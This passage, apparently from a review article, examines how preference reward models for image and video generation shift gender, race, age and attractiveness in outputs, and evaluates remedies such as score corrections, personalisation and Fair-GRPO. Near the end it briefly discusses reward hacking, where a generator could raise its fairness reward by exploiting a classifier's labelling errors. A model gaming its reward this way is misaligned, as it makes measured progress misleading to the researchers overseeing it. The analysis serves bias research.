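| HPS version 2 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPS version 2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Model trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Model trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

For gender, the shift matches the direction of the reward's preference in every row. The last two rows give the best evidence that the preference causes the shift. They come from two reward models that the researchers trained on the same 2.94 million pairs of images. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The researchers marked the man's image as better for one model and the woman's for the other. Reversing the labels alone changed the share of men in the videos from 98% to 65%.

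The size of the shift is much less predictable. Version 2.1 only slightly prefers women, yet it reduced the share of men more than the model trained to prefer women did. Perhaps version 2.1 rewards another quality that was more common in this generator's videos of women, such as conventional attractiveness.

The effect of version 2.1 also depends on how developers use it. T2V-Turbo is another model based on VideoCrafter-2, and its developers tuned it with version 2.1 and two other rewards. Its share of men rose from 88% to 92%, whereas the share fell when Cai's team used version 2.1 alone. InstructVideo, tuned with version 2, showed 76% men compared with 74% for the generator it came from, but that difference could be due to chance.

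On ethnicity, the paper reports that both versions of HPS greatly reduced the overrepresentation of White people. This is a mistake in how the researchers used their measure, which is a group's share of the videos minus an equal share. With seven groups, an equal share should always be one seventh. But the published numbers add up to zero only across the groups that actually appeared, so the equal share must have changed from row to row. Before tuning, four groups appeared, and White people had a deviation of 0.64. Adding an equal share of 0.25 gives 89%. After tuning with version 2, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared. The deviation fell to 0.37, but an equal share was now 0.50, which gives 87%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the disappearance of Black and East Asian people. (The text also reports a change of −0.4352 in Latino representation under version 2.1, but in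 the table this number is the change in the gender score for Latino people.)

The actual changes in the share of White people are only a few percentage points in either direction. These are too small to show a clear effect, because there were only about 420 videos per model and the ethnicity labels differed from human judgments on about one video in six.

Tuning also made people's apparent identity more consistent within each video. The share of videos in which every frame had the same ethnicity label rose from 57% to 71% with version 2 and 83% with version 2.1. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes a stereotyped portrayal more natural-looking and harder to notice. The increase may just mean that the tuned generators' videos flicker less.

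These results are hard to reconcile with the 89.2% from noise optimisation. If tuning with HPS had turned 89.2% of the non-White people in these videos White, White people would have appeared in nearly 99% of them, not 87% or 93%. But the two procedures are very different. Noise optimisation optimises each image separately for 100 steps, starting from noise that the researchers had to search for. Tuning changes one set of weights for all prompts, and the non-White people in Cai's videos came from ordinary random noise, which may be less easily disturbed. The 89.2% therefore shows how strongly HPS can change the people in a picture under noise optimisation, but it isn't an estimate for every generator tuned with the score.

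## Attractive and young faces score higher

Mannering and colleagues asked whether an attractive face makes people judge the whole picture as better, and whether preference scores have the same tendency. They tested human rankings first, then the scores, then images optimised for the scores.

### Ranking photographs that people think are generated

Mannering and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding study volunteers, and analysed the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality", others by "aesthetic preference". All believed that every face was AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the rest came from a generator trained on that collection. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

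The main test used only the two photographs in each set, because photographs have no generation errors for people to notice. Suppose someone rated two photographs 70 and 50 for attractiveness. The set counts as +20 if they ranked the first one higher and −20 if they ranked it lower. The researchers averaged these differences for each participant. If attractiveness were unrelated to rank, the averages should scatter around zero.

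People tended to give higher ranks to the photographs they found attractive, with a p-value of 0.0018 for the fidelity wording and 0.0006 for the aesthetic wording. If there were no real link, a result at least as strong as the first would turn up in about two studies in 1,000. These p-values are evidence of a link but don't measure its strength, and the paper doesn't report the average difference in attractiveness.

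The fidelity result is more surprising because those participants were asked about the image's quality, not its appeal. An experiment by Makowski and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They briefly showed people real faces, told them that some were generated, and found that people were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it first. A general habit of praising earlier choices should have raised familiarity ratings too, but familiarity had no significant link with rank, which is partial evidence against this explanation. Trustworthiness was linked with rank, although the evidence was weaker. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None had CelebA's "blurry" label, but the more attractive celebrities may have had better lighting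 or better photographers.

### How attractive faces could change a leaderboard

Leaderboards like LMArena combine many such choices into one rating per generator. Mannering and colleagues simulated this with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The expected result of a match depends on the gap between the two ratings:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

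After each match, the winner gains K × (1 − its expected win rate) points and the loser drops by the same amount. In the simulation, both sides start at 1500 and K is 64, so the first winner rises to 1532 and the loser falls to 1468. If the same side wins again, it gains only 26 points, because its expected win rate is now 59%. The expected win rate follows the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, with about 174 Elo points equal to a score gap of 1.

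The researchers compared two groups of faces from their study, the less attractive photographs (average rating 34.1) and the more attractive generated faces (average rating 67.9). They ran 10,000 simulations with the participants' choices in random order. On average, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%.

The reverse comparison matched the more attractive photographs (attractiveness 63.5) against the less attractive generated faces (53.7). This time the photographs led by 12 points, an expected win rate of 52%, but under the fidelity wording they trailed by 3. A ten-point advantage in attractiveness therefore made little difference. In simulations with other gaps, the more attractive side tended to do better, although the results were uneven.

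The published standard error of 0.6 points understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the random order of the matches, not how much the lead would change with 47 different people. The team selection also depended on attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measurement of distortion in a real one.

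Attractiveness can distort a real leaderboard only if some generators make more attractive people than others. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found large differences between generators. They had 550 US adults rate, from 1 to 7, the attractiveness of people in photographs and of faces generated from prompts that never mentioned looks. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. The study can't show whether preference training or something else made the generated faces attractive. The effect on a general leaderboard would be smaller than in the simulation, because many prompts don't ask for a person.

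### Editing one feature at a time

HPS version 2.1 can score an attractive face above an unattractive one even when the attractive face has more visible flaws. Mannering and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, to generate "a photo of an attractive face". They then blurred the picture and used GPT-Image-2, a much stronger model from 2026, to restore it as an unattractive face. The older model's picture has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, while the newer model's picture has no obvious faults. Against the caption "a photo of a face", the older model's picture scored about 30 and the newer model's about 26.

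To test this more systematically, the researchers edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a diffusion autoencoder. This model turns an image into a code and back, and changing the code in a particular direction adds or removes a feature, such as a moustache. CelebA has labels for 40 features, including "attractive". The researchers made four edits of random strength for each feature and portrait, 16,000 images in all, and scored them against the same neutral caption. The table lists the features whose edit strength correlated most strongly with each score.

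| Model | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS version 2.1 | Attractive, 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 | Oval face, 0.49 |
| HPS version 3 | Attractive, 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 | Chubby, −0.45 |
| PickScore | Attractive, 0.64 | Young, 0.56 | Oval face, 0.55 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes, −0.39 | Necklace, −0.34 | Bushy eyebrows, 0.32 |
| CLIP | Heavy make-up, −0.33 | Bushy eyebrows, 0.33 | Lipstick, −0.31 |
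| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair, 0.37 | Pointy nose, 0.35 | Earrings, 0.34 |

Attractiveness was also the strongest feature for MPS and the fourth strongest for ImageReward, at 0.30. Youth was the fifth strongest for version 3, at 0.37, but wasn't among the top five for version 2.1.

The researchers included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls on the grounds that neither had trained on human preferences. CLIP is a good control for version 2.1, which is a CLIP model with further training. CLIP's scores show a different pattern, which suggests that version 2.1 learned to favour attractive faces from people's choices. The LAION predictor is a poor control because it did learn from people's ratings of images, though not from pairwise comparisons. Version 3 has no proper control, since it was built on Qwen2-VL, which the study didn't test.

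The features are also hard to compare with one another, because making a face more "attractive" may change its skin, weight and apparent age at once, while adding a necklace changes only a small part of the picture. Attractiveness may therefore rank first partly because its edit changes more. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may alter related features or image quality.

Changing the caption didn't remove the effect in either version of HPS. The researchers tried an empty caption, one that named the edited feature, and a language model's description of each image. The descriptions tended to weaken the correlation with attractiveness, but they eliminated it only for ImageReward.

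### The check on real photographs

Real photographs avoid the problem of editing damage. The researchers tested version 3 on them because it was the only score in the study trained on both photographs and generated images. They used CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of 5,500 portraits with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both datasets.

A correlation of 0.35 is a clear link, but it means that attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in score. The researchers also ran a regression on the CelebA-HQ scores with a penalty that removes the weaker predictors first. "Attractive" stayed in the model well after the other 39 labels had dropped out, so its link to the score probably doesn't just reflect youth or an oval face. It could still reflect something without a label, such as good lighting.

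The correlation was similar or weaker in generated images. Using 9,000 faces from each of five generators, the researchers compared the scores with a classifier's predictions of attractiveness. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 for version 2.1 and from 0.09 to 0.35 for version 3. Each image had a prompt describing the face, and the generated faces may have varied less in attractiveness than the edited portraits. These figures are a better guide than 0.68 to how much attractiveness affects an ordinary score, but even a weak correlation can matter when a program searches for the highest score.

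### Asking for an unattractive face

To test such a search, the researchers ran ReNO for 20 steps with version 2.1 as the reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They optimised 5,000 images for each of three generators. Their classifier rated attractiveness from 0 to 1.

On PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the optimised images showed the opposite of what the prompt described. The average HPS rose from 28.4 to 34.8. If version 2.1's temperature is 0.01, a gap of 6.4 points corresponds to a predicted 998 in 1,000 people preferring the new picture for that prompt. Some of the HPS increase probably came from other changes, such as colour or detail. On SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

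The generator returning to its default could explain some of the change in the race experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers started from ordinary random noise and PixArt-α's default for the prompt was an unattractive face. Swapping one random noise for another would have left the average near 0.15, so the reward is the likely cause of the change. A run with CLIP as the reward would test whether any optimisation of this strength stops the word "unattractive" from affecting the image.

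Changing the generator's weights had a similar effect. The researchers used AlignProp and prompts from HPD to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 for higher HPS v2.1 scores. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 faces from a separate set of descriptions, and predicted attractiveness tended to rise.

### What the classifier calls attractive

These results depend on what the classifier learned from CelebA's labels. It matched 81% of the labels in a held-out set, but people often disagree about which faces are attractive. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators disagreed about "attractive" on 377 images and about eyeglasses on only 3, out of a sample of 1,000 according to *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025). The classifier has therefore learned one group's standard of beauty, which many people may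 not share.

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found that this standard is closely tied to youth and gender. They grouped CelebA's faces by their other labels. In the group with mostly youthful features, make-up and jewellery, about 75% of the women had the "attractive" label, compared with 28% of the men. They also trained a model on only the other 39 labels, without images. It predicted "attractive" correctly 79% of the time, almost as often as Mannering's classifier, which used the whole image and reached 81%. Much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.87 could therefore come from faces becoming younger, more feminine or more made up, whether or not people would find them more attractive.

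Alvero and colleagues compared three automatic measures of attractiveness with their human ratings and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61. One measure, based on CelebA, scored women 0.45 standard deviations higher than men, while another, trained on SCUT-FBP5500, scored men 0.15 standard deviations higher than women.

This disagreement is useful because Mannering's classifier has a second output trained on the SCUT-FBP5500 ratings. In a smaller run on PixArt-α, the researchers optimised 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. The second output rose for all three. If it scores men slightly higher, as Alvero's version does, then faces becoming more feminine can't explain the rise. Human ratings of the images before and after optimisation would be better evidence than either output.

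### More women in one study, higher scores for men in another

Mannering and colleagues used a different classifier to measure changes in gender and age in the same 300 images. Most faces kept their perceived gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most also stayed in the same age group, but nearly all of those that changed became younger, many moving into the group aged 16 to 24.

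Generators may favour youth even without this extra optimisation. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters placed 74% of the generated people they assessed in a younger age group. The study's prompts were about beauty, so the figure may not apply to ordinary requests.

The shift toward women seems to conflict with the finding by Abdel Magid and colleagues that HPS ranks White men above White women, but different versions of HPS may explain this. Mannering's team used version 2.1, while Abdel Magid's may have used version 2. In tests by Cai and colleagues, version 2 strongly favoured men and version 2.1 slightly favoured women.

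But version 2.1's preference for women in Cai's test was only 0.10 standard deviations, which seems too small to explain a ratio of 61 to 3. The score may instead be rewarding features that the classifier associates with women. Version 2.1 gives higher scores to slimmer, more oval faces with rosier cheeks. As optimisation strengthens these features in a man's face, the classifier may start to label it female, even if gender itself does not affect the score.

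This could happen even with a score that ranks men higher in matched images. Unlike the differences within a matched set, the changes made by optimisation can affect any part of the face. The prompts also differed. Abdel Magid's team asked about jobs and character traits, while Mannering's asked only for a face. To separate these explanations, researchers could score the matched sets with both versions using the prompt "a photo of a face", then repeat the optimisation with version 2.

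### Can an accurate preference be a bias?

One can object to calling any of this a bias, because HPS is supposed to predict which picture people will choose. If people tend to choose pictures of attractive faces, a model that ignored attractiveness would make worse predictions. Even Guo and colleagues, who criticise preference models for favouring beauty, write that the behaviour "should not be interpreted as a technical failure".

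The objection is reasonable when the prompt leaves the matter open, since most people presumably want a good-looking result. It is weaker when researchers use the score to measure quality. A higher average HPS is supposed to mean that a generator has improved, but the generator may only be making better-looking people. Human choices don't solve this problem. In the user study, participants told to judge fidelity still tended to favour attractive faces, even between two real photographs. If attractiveness influenced their judgement of fidelity, a model that predicted their rankings perfectly would repeat the error.

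The contractors whose choices trained HPS weren't necessarily making this mistake. Contractors for HPDv2 were told to consider aesthetic appeal, so one who preferred an attractive face was following instructions. In that case, the error is treating their choices as a measure of technical quality. Mannering and colleagues didn't check how often the contractors chose the more attractive face, so the link between their choices and the score is an inference.

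When the prompt asks for an unattractive face, the score may be inaccurate. A novelist who wants a picture of a plain-looking character would presumably choose the plain face, but version 2.1 gives the attractive one a much higher score. Testing this would require showing people the prompt with both pictures and asking which they would choose, which the study didn't do. The score is meant to predict that choice, so it would be wrong unless most people chose the attractive face.

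An accurate classifier can also reproduce an unfair standard. Park and He make this argument about CelebA's labels. They compared the group of youthful faces wearing makeup with a group whose features included grey hair, a double chin and facial hair. The estimated chance of an "attractive" label fell from 75% to 6% for women, and from 28% to 10% for men. The second group contained few women, and its men and women may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that annotators judged the same features differently. But if they did, a perfectly accurate classifier would penalise women more than men for looking old.

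Attractive generated faces may also affect people who never chose the pictures. Alvero and colleagues had 570 US adults assess job applicants whose profiles included a photograph or a generated face. Participants who saw highly attractive generated faces recommended 72.5% of a separate group of real applicants for interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only real faces. The researchers picked the generated faces for their attractiveness, and these faces may have differed in other ways, such as polish. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of ordinary generated images, or of HPS, but it does show that correctly predicting a user's choice doesn't establish that the result is harmless.

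Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt specifies it, and they built a correction intended to do this. Their rule would stop the score from rewarding a generator just for making better-looking people. But it would also remove the preference for attractive faces when the prompt doesn't mention looks, which is when the argument for calling that preference accurate is strongest.

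## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Mannering and colleagues' correction applies to a finished score. Researchers can also intervene earlier, by changing how they collect human choices, or later, by changing how they optimise a generator. They have tested most of the later remedies only for image quality, so there is little evidence on whether those remedies change who appears in the pictures.

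### Changing the question

The easiest remedy is to reword the instructions. In the user study on faces, people who ranked images by "image fidelity/quality" favoured attractive faces less than people who ranked them by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.028). The study split only 47 participants between the two wordings, so the result needs repeating.

The effect of rewording also seems small. In the simulated leaderboard, the attractive generated faces finished 131 points ahead of the less attractive photographs under the aesthetic wording (an expected win rate of 68%) and 117 points ahead under the fidelity wording (66%). The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in more than attractiveness, but it suggests that rewording alone would leave most of the preference in place. Participants who took longer over the survey tended to show less bias, although that link wasn't statistically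 significant.

Xu and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure to collect the choices behind ImageReward. Annotators first categorised each prompt and flagged any problems. They then rated every image separately for prompt fidelity, image fidelity and harmlessness, and finally ranked the four to nine images from best to worst, with written guidance on how to trade one quality against another. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. This work took two months and produced about a sixth as many comparisons as HPDv2 contains.

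Mannering and colleagues suggest that rating the qualities first may draw people's attention to image quality and slow them down. In the test, ImageReward's scores correlated less strongly with edited attractiveness, at 0.30, than the scores of either version of HPS. But ImageReward also has a different starting model and different training images, so the rating procedure may not explain the difference. To find out, researchers would have to collect choices on the same images with and without the ratings, then train the same model on each set.

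The procedure didn't prevent other biases. Annotators had rated every training image for harmlessness, but in tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, optimising for ImageReward still turned most non-White people White. On one generator, it also sexualised women more than men.

### Recording who made each choice

Some projects keep the information about annotators that HPDv2 and the published records of HPDv3 lack. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a collection of safety ratings for generated images that includes the raters' demographics. When judging whether images were biased, Black raters agreed more closely than others with raters applying a written policy. Latino raters disagreed more about explicit content.

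*CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings of generated images from people in several countries. Raters aged 45 and over tended to give lower scores for how well an image fitted its prompt. Men and women gave different average scores in several countries, though not in Germany, Brazil or Poland. Agreement among raters within each country was modest, between 0.24 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

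Recruiting a few people from each country may miss important differences within it. For example, in *Back to the Communities* (2025), two French-speaking Swiss raters gave an image made for the prompt "Generate an image of a person in Switzerland" 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1.

With such records, researchers could report a score's accuracy for each group. But a varied panel alone wouldn't remove a preference that most people in every group share, and the preference for attractive faces may be one of these.

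### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues' correction leaves the human choices and the model alone and adjusts each score afterwards:

new score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information between attractiveness and new score

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, while λ sets the weight given to independence. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so β₁ only keeps the average score where it was.

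The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images of faces from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. The prompts described the faces without mentioning attractiveness. The table gives the correlation between predicted attractiveness and score before and after the correction.

| Generator | Version 2.1, before | After | Version 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
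| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The paper doesn't report the fitted values of β₀ and β₁, but the correlations give rough estimates. To lower the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09, the formula has to subtract about 0.245 standard deviations of score for each standard deviation of attractiveness. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then β₀ is about −2.5 and β₁ is about 1.5.

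Now take an attractive face (0.9) that scores 9.0 and a plainer one (0.3) that scores 8.5:

attractive face: 9.0 − 2.5 × 0.9 + 1.5 = 8.25

plainer face: 8.5 − 2.5 × 0.3 + 1.5 = 9.25

The plainer face is now a point ahead. If we ignore version 3's spreads, the predicted share of people choosing the attractive face falls from 62% to 27%. Most changes are smaller, and under the same assumptions the old and new scores correlate at 0.97. But if people would choose the attractive face, the correction makes the prediction worse. The researchers didn't measure how much the correction reduces preference accuracy.

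As tested, the correction also wouldn't remove the bias from a leaderboard. The researchers fitted it separately for each generator, so β₁ restores each generator's original average. A generator that makes everyone attractive would keep its whole advantage over one that doesn't. To remove that advantage, they would need to use the same β₀ and β₁ for every generator.

A larger problem is that the formula needs an attractiveness rating for every image, and with thousands of images, only another model can supply them. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits this model's biases. Their predictor was trained on CelebA, whose "attractive" label is closely tied to youth and femininity. If people find a woman's face and a man's face equally attractive but the predictor rates the woman's 0.2 higher, the example correction takes an extra 0.5 points off the woman's score. The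 correction would then introduce a gender bias while still reducing the correlation it was designed to reduce. The researchers used the same predictor to evaluate the correction, so their results can't reveal this kind of error.

They also didn't optimise a generator for the corrected score. Optimisation might produce faces that people find attractive but the predictor doesn't rate as attractive, which would bring the original problem back. A working system would also need to recognise prompts that ask for an attractive face, since the correction should not apply to those.

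### Several scores instead of one

Another approach is to score different qualities separately, so that developers can see what they are rewarding. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) does this for aesthetics, prompt fidelity and detail. But in the face-editing test, its score correlated more strongly with attractiveness than with any other feature, at 0.49. This may be because attractiveness affects the separate judgements too, as it did when people ranked photographs by fidelity.

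*OneReward* (2025) trained one vision-language model to compare edited images on the quality named in the question. It found prompt fidelity easier to judge than visual quality, probably because vision-language models have already learned to match images with text. Judgments are therefore least certain for visual quality, where attractiveness is more likely to interfere.

Some developers combine existing scores. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes a method that gives each training pair five separate labels, one from the human choice and one each from HPS version 2, PickScore, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. This preserves disagreements that a single label would hide, but four of the five labels come from models with their own biases.

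Combining scores also can't remove a bias they share. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between ImageReward and an aesthetic score. Suppose two scores with that correlation are each half a standard deviation higher for one group of images than for another. Averaging them leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.92, so the gap grows slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55 standard deviations.

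### A score for each person

A personalised score can serve people whose taste differs from the majority's. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings from roughly 200 people. Fifteen people rated each of 5,077 images from two recent generators, and the dataset includes the raters' age, gender and nationality.

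The researchers trained a model that takes the image, the prompt and a description of the user, and learns a vector for each user's taste. A new user must supply 15 ratings, which the model uses to find the five most similar people in the training data and blend their vectors.

On new users, the model correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPS version 3. Training on ratings of the same kind of image probably gave the model only a small advantage, because the two models' accuracies were almost equal, at 68.0% and 67.7%, when the researchers removed the user information and tested both on average ratings.

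The benefit of personalisation should be clearest when two users disagree about the same pair. A single score for everyone can match only one of them, so its accuracy is 50%. The personalised model reached 61.4% for users in its training data but only 55.2% for new ones, so it learns fairly little about a new user from 15 ratings.

Maerten and colleagues also used the scores to steer a generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 made an image from each, and the program kept the variation with the highest score as the starting point for the next round. Six users then compared the results for 18 prompts, without knowing how each image had been made. The table shows Elo ratings calculated from their choices.

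| Images optimised for | Rating |
|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste, according to PAMELA | 1065 |
| Another user's taste, according to PAMELA | 1038 |
| Nothing (the original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPS version 3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general image-quality score | 922 |

Optimising for version 3 made the images slightly worse to these viewers. The original images scored 57 points higher, which means viewers would choose them about 58% of the time. Images matched to the viewer's own taste scored 27 points higher than those matched to another user's, a 54% win rate. Most of PAMELA's lead over version 3 came from being a better reward for everyone in the study rather than from personalisation. The study included only six people, too few to know how widely this applies.

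Images steered toward younger users' taste had more saturated colours. Maerten and colleagues conclude that existing scores overfit to the taste of dominant annotator groups. The annotators for HPS were mostly young adults, which is consistent with that conclusion. But the evidence consists of example images, and nobody has tested whether a score trained on older annotators' preferences would favour less colourful images.

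Other methods need less data per person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns how much weight each user gives to several existing scores, and it outperformed the best single score in a controlled test. However, the users in that test were simulated and chose images by a weighted sum of the same scores, which is an ideal case for the method. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer a user's criteria from a few earlier choices, without training on each user.

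Personalisation mainly addresses annotator bias. It may do nothing about output shift, because someone who tends to choose images of young White people will get more of them. None of these studies measured whether personalised optimisation changes the race, gender or age of the people shown.

### Limiting the optimisation

A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator reduces every change, wanted or not. In the earlier calculation with a half-point gap in score, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the favoured group's share from 99.6% to 71%. But if that group consists of images with well-formed hands, the same penalty blocks most of the improvement. At best, the penalty keeps the original proportions, which may already be skewed. For example, the video generator that Cai and colleagues tuned already showed far more men than women.

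ReNO's built-in rule for realistic noise didn't stop the shift toward White people, but that rule is too weak to show what a stronger penalty during training would do. None of the audits varied the strength of such a penalty to measure its effect on race or gender.

Early stopping has a similar trade-off. It can prevent the worst colours and collapses, which appear after a certain number of steps. But when Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion, attractiveness tended to rise with each pass through the data, so there was no obvious point at which to stop.

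Tests of pairwise rewards such as Pref-GRPO have measured only image quality and prompt fidelity. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) extends Pref-GRPO by combining an image's overall win rate with its win rates on separate qualities. This could prevent one quality from dominating, but a judge that consistently favors one group's faces will still give images of that group more wins.

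Adding an object detector to HPS only partly solved the quality problems that Hong and colleagues found, so they built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

ArtifactReward was built without retraining the vision-language model. A program used about 200 examples to rewrite the model's question repeatedly until the answers separated clean images from flawed ones. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the 202 test pairs on which HPS did barely better than chance. That figure is a fair estimate only if the test excluded the examples used for tuning.

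Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetic quality from 0.61 to 0.55. Consistency with the prompt barely changed. Developers may well accept that trade-off. However, the experiment didn't measure demographics, and because ArtifactReward detects flaws such as bent rackets and extra limbs, there is no reason to expect it to penalize images for showing only White people.

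T2V-Turbo, the video generator tuned with HPS version 2.1 and two other models, generated slightly more men after tuning than before. This comparison is the closest thing to a demographic test of a combined reward.

### Rewarding a balanced set of images

Developers can also reward balance directly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced Fair-GRPO, which generates a group of images for one prompt and uses a classifier to label the gender, age and race of the person in each. If N is the number of images and N_k is the number in category k, an image in that category gets the reward

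log((N − N_k) / N_k)

Suppose six of eight images show men. Each image of a man gets a reward of log(2/6), or −1.1, and each image of a woman gets log(6/2), or +1.1. If the split is four to four, every image gets zero. For characteristics with more than two categories, the program subtracts the average reward so that an equal split still gives zero. It then adds up the rewards for gender, age and race. Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

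The researchers' fairness index runs from 0 to 1. It measures how evenly the groups appear for neutral prompts and for prompts with words such as "professional" or "aggressive" that tend to produce less varied people. The table compares Fair-GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of faces. The CLIP score and PickScore are multiplied by 100.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Fairness index | CLIP score | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
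|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 22.9 | 21.2 | 5.79 |
| Fine-tuned on faces | 0.62 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 5.34 |
| Fair-GRPO | 0.68 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 5.76 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the index rose from 0.66 to 0.79, and the aesthetic score again fell slightly. The improvement is substantial, but much imbalance remains. A two-way split of 82 to 18 would also score 0.68 on the measure of evenness behind the index.

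Image quality seems to drop only slightly, although all these measures are automatic. A learned score is a poor measure of how much quality is lost by reducing bias, because it may fall when the people in the pictures change, even if the pictures are no worse.

Chen and colleagues argue that they avoided reward hacking because the fairness index rose along with the reward. But both depend on the same classifier, which labelled gender, age and race all correctly in 89.7% of 518 test images. A generator could raise both scores by exploiting the classifier's errors, so human labels would be a better check. The experiment also didn't use HPS as a reward, so it doesn't show whether a fairness reward would still be effective when it conflicts with HPS.

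A preference reward can also lean the opposite way from the generator. Cai and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer women, and using it reduced the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%. They deliberately didn't train a neutral model, arguing that it would reinforce the existing imbalance. A neutral reward wouldn't correct the imbalance, but it should preserve it rather than increase it, because a score gap of zero leaves the odds unchanged in the formula for optimisation with a penalty.

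A better overall ratio can also hide stereotypes. Tuning with the model that scored women higher shifted activities such as baking and sweeping toward women, while tuning with the model that scored men higher shifted exercising and rowing toward men. If the added women are mostly baking and sweeping, the overall ratio becomes more balanced but the portrayals become more stereotyped. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of training data to find a better balance, but they didn't test any mixtures.

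Other methods do not use the reward. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) use a projection to reduce gender and racial bias in an existing generator, and report a moderate loss of image quality and prompt fidelity. *Debias Anything* (2026) connects a generator to a vision-language model and uses pairs of text prompts to steer a batch of images toward chosen proportions, without needing labelled examples of each group. Developers could apply such methods after preference training, but whether they would undo a shift caused by HPS is an open question.

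### Someone has to choose the target

Each of these remedies requires deciding which features should not count. Mannering and colleagues decided that attractiveness should matter only when the prompt specifies it. Chen and colleagues chose equal shares for five racial categories, one of which is "Others", and their method would work just as well with different targets.

Reasonable targets can conflict even for a short prompt. Suppose 85% of the people in some occupation are women, and a user asks for a picture of someone doing that job. Under an equal-shares rule, half the images would show a woman, and under a rule that follows the workforce, 85% would. If images were selected by a score that predicts the most popular choice, they might all show women. The right target may also depend on whether the image is for a recruitment poster or a documentary illustration. If the prompt names a historical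 figure, none of these rules should apply.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) points out that existing remedies usually leave the target implicit, so users can't easily inspect or contest it. Publishing the target would help. Cai and colleagues go further and recommend consulting the affected communities, but the three Swiss raters show that people from the same country may disagree about what a fair picture of them looks like.
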